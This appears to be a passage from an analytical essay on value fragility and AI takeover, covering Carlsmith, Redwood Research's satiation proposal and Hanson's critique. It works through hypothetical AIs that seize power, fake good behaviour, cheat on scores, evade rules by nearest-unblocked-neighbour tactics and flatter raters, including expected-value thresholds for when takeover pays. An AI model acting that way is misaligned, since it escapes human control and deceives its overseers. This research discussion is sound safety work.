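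*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic. It suggests that people care about others by simulating what they would want and then valuing those outcomes. For example, someone with no interest in dolls can be pleased that a friend has found a new one for her collection, and would want to know if she lost interest in the hobby. An AI that follows instructions well already has to model what people want, so it might need only one further component to care about them. The essay acknowledges that human kindness may rely on people having similar brains, and that an AI might care about only one person or group.

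Much depends on what that further component makes the AI value. If the AI values the outcome that its simulated friend would prefer, it has to improve the real friend's life, but if it values having a pleased friend in its simulation, it can create another substitute without involving the real friend.

### Strange motives and firm refusals

An AI could also have a bad preference and refuse to act on it. Carlsmith accepts value fragility for an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can: the outcome would be bad unless the AI gave real weight to exactly the right values. He thinks current methods would probably give such an AI the wrong values, so he concludes that developers shouldn't build one. He argues that they should instead build AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error.

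In his main example, one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty and won't lie to gain power. Another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same honest behaviour throughout training. The second AI will behave differently in some situations, but it is dangerous only if one of them gives it a real chance to take power and it then does something catastrophic. Two honest people may disagree about what counts as a lie in bizarre cases, yet most people would trust both in ordinary ones.

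Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph and making the most catlike image possible. A system with a somewhat odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats, but the image that best fits its concept will reflect whatever is oddest about that concept. The euphoric images fit this comparison, since a search for the images a model most preferred produced noise.

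Following a rule against drugging people is more like recognising something than searching for it. If an AI has a slightly odd idea of what counts as drugging, it may misjudge some medicines, but it will probably still reject a plan to sedate everyone. Errors are more dangerous in an AI that maximises contentment, because it searches for plans that exploit the errors in its idea of contentment. Carlsmith adds that even if an AI tried to take the most "schmonest" action possible, where "schmonest" is a slightly wrong version of "honest", the result might be peculiar but wouldn't usually require taking over the world.

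Carlsmith also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that strange motives would lead to a takeover. They argue that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning the AI would always want more resources. But the probability depends heavily on how many preferences the AI has. If each one independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 50 preferences has a 92% chance of having at least one open-ended preference, while an AI with five has only a 23% chance. Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AIs will have a large number of preferences.

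Even an open-ended preference might not lead an AI to attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and dislikes the necessary methods enough to subtract 20 from either takeover result. It will try only if it expects to succeed more than 80% of the time. If it finds a method it doesn't mind, the threshold falls to 60%. If success is also certain, it will take over even when cooperation is worth 99. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares effectively assume this last situation, in which the AI is sure to succeed by a method it doesn't mind.

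He describes several difficulties with his own proposal. Developers will want some AIs to pursue results over years, such as making a company profitable, and any rule will sometimes get in the way of those results. An AI that mustn't lie may therefore find a way to seize power without lying, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. An AI that mustn't drug people might persuade them to drug themselves. Something similar happened in training when Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about tickets, and the model learned to talk people out of travelling.

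An AI that gives infinite weight to a rule such as honesty may become obsessed with reducing the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules with limited weight, but if the weight is too low, the AI will break them when enough is at stake. It might also obey a rule itself but build another AI that doesn't.

A reader commenting on the essay argued that rules are an unnatural target for a system that plans towards results, and that even an AI whose task came from its operator would see an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that this is plausible but not inevitable, because developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no opportunity to do serious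 harm, and test it again before giving it such an opportunity.

He still calls powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary", partly because such motives are harder to predict and partly because an AI might fake good behaviour. He mainly puts his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people find a safer method before anyone builds a superintelligence. So his argument is much less reassuring about the kind of optimiser in the dominance claim. But he is right that nobody has yet made as detailed a case for the fragility of rules as for the fragility of long-term goals.

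### Giving the AI what it wants

If an AI's strange preference takes few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it's compatible with being a good person, and most people will steal only if they have no honest way to eat.

Its main example is an AI that wants high scores. Developers could promise it nearly the maximum score on every task where they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. They could even compute how the score would normally change the model, without using the changed model. The AI would then have less reason to cheat. If it also wanted to be helpful, that motive might have more influence on its work.

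An AI that liked euphoric images would be another obvious candidate, since showing it one takes almost no resources, but an AI that wanted as many simulated admirers as possible would not be. The essay also excludes preferences for causing harm, for influencing the AI models that a company relies on, and for anything that happens far away or in the distant future, where developers can't control what the AI gets.

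To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no preference between the two. In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would then attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was greater than

0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying.

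The system needs about an 89% chance of success if its confidence in the developers is 90%, but only about a 30% chance if its confidence is 30%.

Redwood Research describes three ways this could fail. The AI may not believe the developers, it may be very sure that it can win, or it may have other preferences that take far more resources to satisfy. In the last case, giving the AI what the developers offer might make things worse. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the 90% is satisfied, the ambitious part would determine nearly everything the AI does. The AI would still be more cautious than a purely ambitious one, since it would lose what the developers give it if they caught it.

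A satisfied AI might also become lazy. Developers could train it to work hard again, but this might teach it to want more than they can easily provide. The essay says satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because a vastly superhuman AI would probably not stay under human control unless it mostly shared people's goals.

There is almost no experimental evidence on this question. The essay reports two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, with another $5 for doing the task well. Euphoric images had little effect on what models agreed to do, so for now they seem too weak to drive a model to do much harm or to gain much cooperation from it.

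Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on satisfiable AIs in another supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* People want only so much oxygen, but many also want to improve the world and would never run out of improvements to make, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Similarly, an AI could satisfy nearly all its desires with one power station and still use the rest of the universe for the one desire that remains.

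An AI with a single modest goal, such as keeping one particular car red, might never finish, because it could always make success slightly more certain, like Arbital's cauldron-filling AI. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and might make the planet uninhabitable while collecting materials. It might also attack people to stop them from building a rival AI.

These are good reasons not to expect a satisfied AI to leave people alone if it doesn't care about them. But an insatiable desire doesn't necessarily override desires that can be satisfied. A philanthropist who can never do enough good still keeps breathing. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 flourishing people, cares a lot about each of them, and also wants an unlimited number of simulations. It will first make sure the 100 people survive and flourish, then use the rest of the universe for simulations.

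### Does the argument condemn our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that their arguments for these fears "prove way too much".

Hanson summarises the book as claiming that knowing how training or natural selection shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances, and that minds that feel joy or contain anything else of value are rare. He argues that both claims would also apply to human descendants, who will change too. Suppose we divide all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful, so by the book's reasoning they will kill us. We would therefore have to prevent any large group from changing. And since the small group will also have changed and lost its joy,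 it's hard to see why anyone should care which group survives.

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that culture already changes human values quickly and makes people very pliable. He also doubted that the number of years matters, rather than how much the creatures involved experience in that time.

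A reply under the review compares values to the design of an engine. An engineer who understands an engine can change it and keep it running, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. On this view, people who enjoy life can deliberately create others who will enjoy it, and the danger comes from leaving the result to chance. Hanson asked whether such informed changes are easier to make in human descendants than in AI.

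*Value is Fragile* had already drawn a similar distinction. Yudkowsky doesn't object to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, as long as their values develop from human ones. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that every change is bad. But most cultural change is unplanned, and if unplanned change ruins values, Hanson is right that people should worry about their great-grandchildren too.

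Carlsmith reaches much the same conclusion in an appendix. The standard case for fragility also predicts that slightly different people, or even one person at different ages, would create worlds that the others find nearly worthless. He doesn't think this refutes the thesis, because AIs differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another. Where the prediction about humans seems worrying, he thinks people should worry about humans too. But he hasn't seen anyone work out the theory rigorously. He also notes that some values aren't fragile. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, for example, would be content with any world without it.

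We can't settle the question from history, because no human has ever been able to optimise the whole future. Tyrants with odd tastes have done enormous harm, but they have always needed other people and eventually died. Carlsmith observes that most people who discuss fragility assume a single optimiser that nobody can restrain. Many people feel that a balance of power would help, though he hasn't yet seen a convincing explanation of why.

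Hanson doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about later desires, and that people will lose all their influence after an early stage. He overstates the second claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares do predict some of what a trained AI will want, such as more resources. If he is right about joy, a galaxy of simulated respondents might contain a lot of happiness, though this would do little for the people it replaced.

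The doubt about influence matters most for the dominance claim. Hanson thinks there might be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. Developers could then treat a preference for substitutes that appeared in a weak AI as an ordinary fault and fix it, as long as the AI didn't interfere.

### What the dominance claim needs

For a preference for substitutes to decide the outcome, all of these conditions have to be true of the same system.

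| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system prefers something that a substitute can satisfy | Measured for flattery and euphoric images, assumed for drugged or simulated people | Training on ratings produced flattery, and models ranked euphoric images above nearly everything else in hypothetical choices |
| Substitutes give it more of what it wants for the same resources | Measured for written answers, argued for people | Models learned padding and jargon that scored well, and the case about people rests on examples such as poultry farming |
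| Its concern for real people is absent, too weak to earn them a share, or open to satisfaction by altered people | Argued | Yudkowsky and Soares describe many ways for partial concern to go wrong, but nobody knows how a trained AI's returns diminish |
| At least one preference that substitutes satisfy is open-ended and long-term | Argued | This is more likely in an AI with many preferences, and Carlsmith doubts that AIs will have so many |
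| No rule, fear of failure or satisfaction with its situation holds it back | Argued for a superintelligence | It might find a way round each rule, but euphoric images had little effect on what current models agreed to do |
| It can obtain substitutes on a huge scale, and neither people nor other AIs can stop it | Assumed | No experiment has given a system this power |
| Developers don't correct the preference in time | Assumed | OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within three days, but that model didn't resist |
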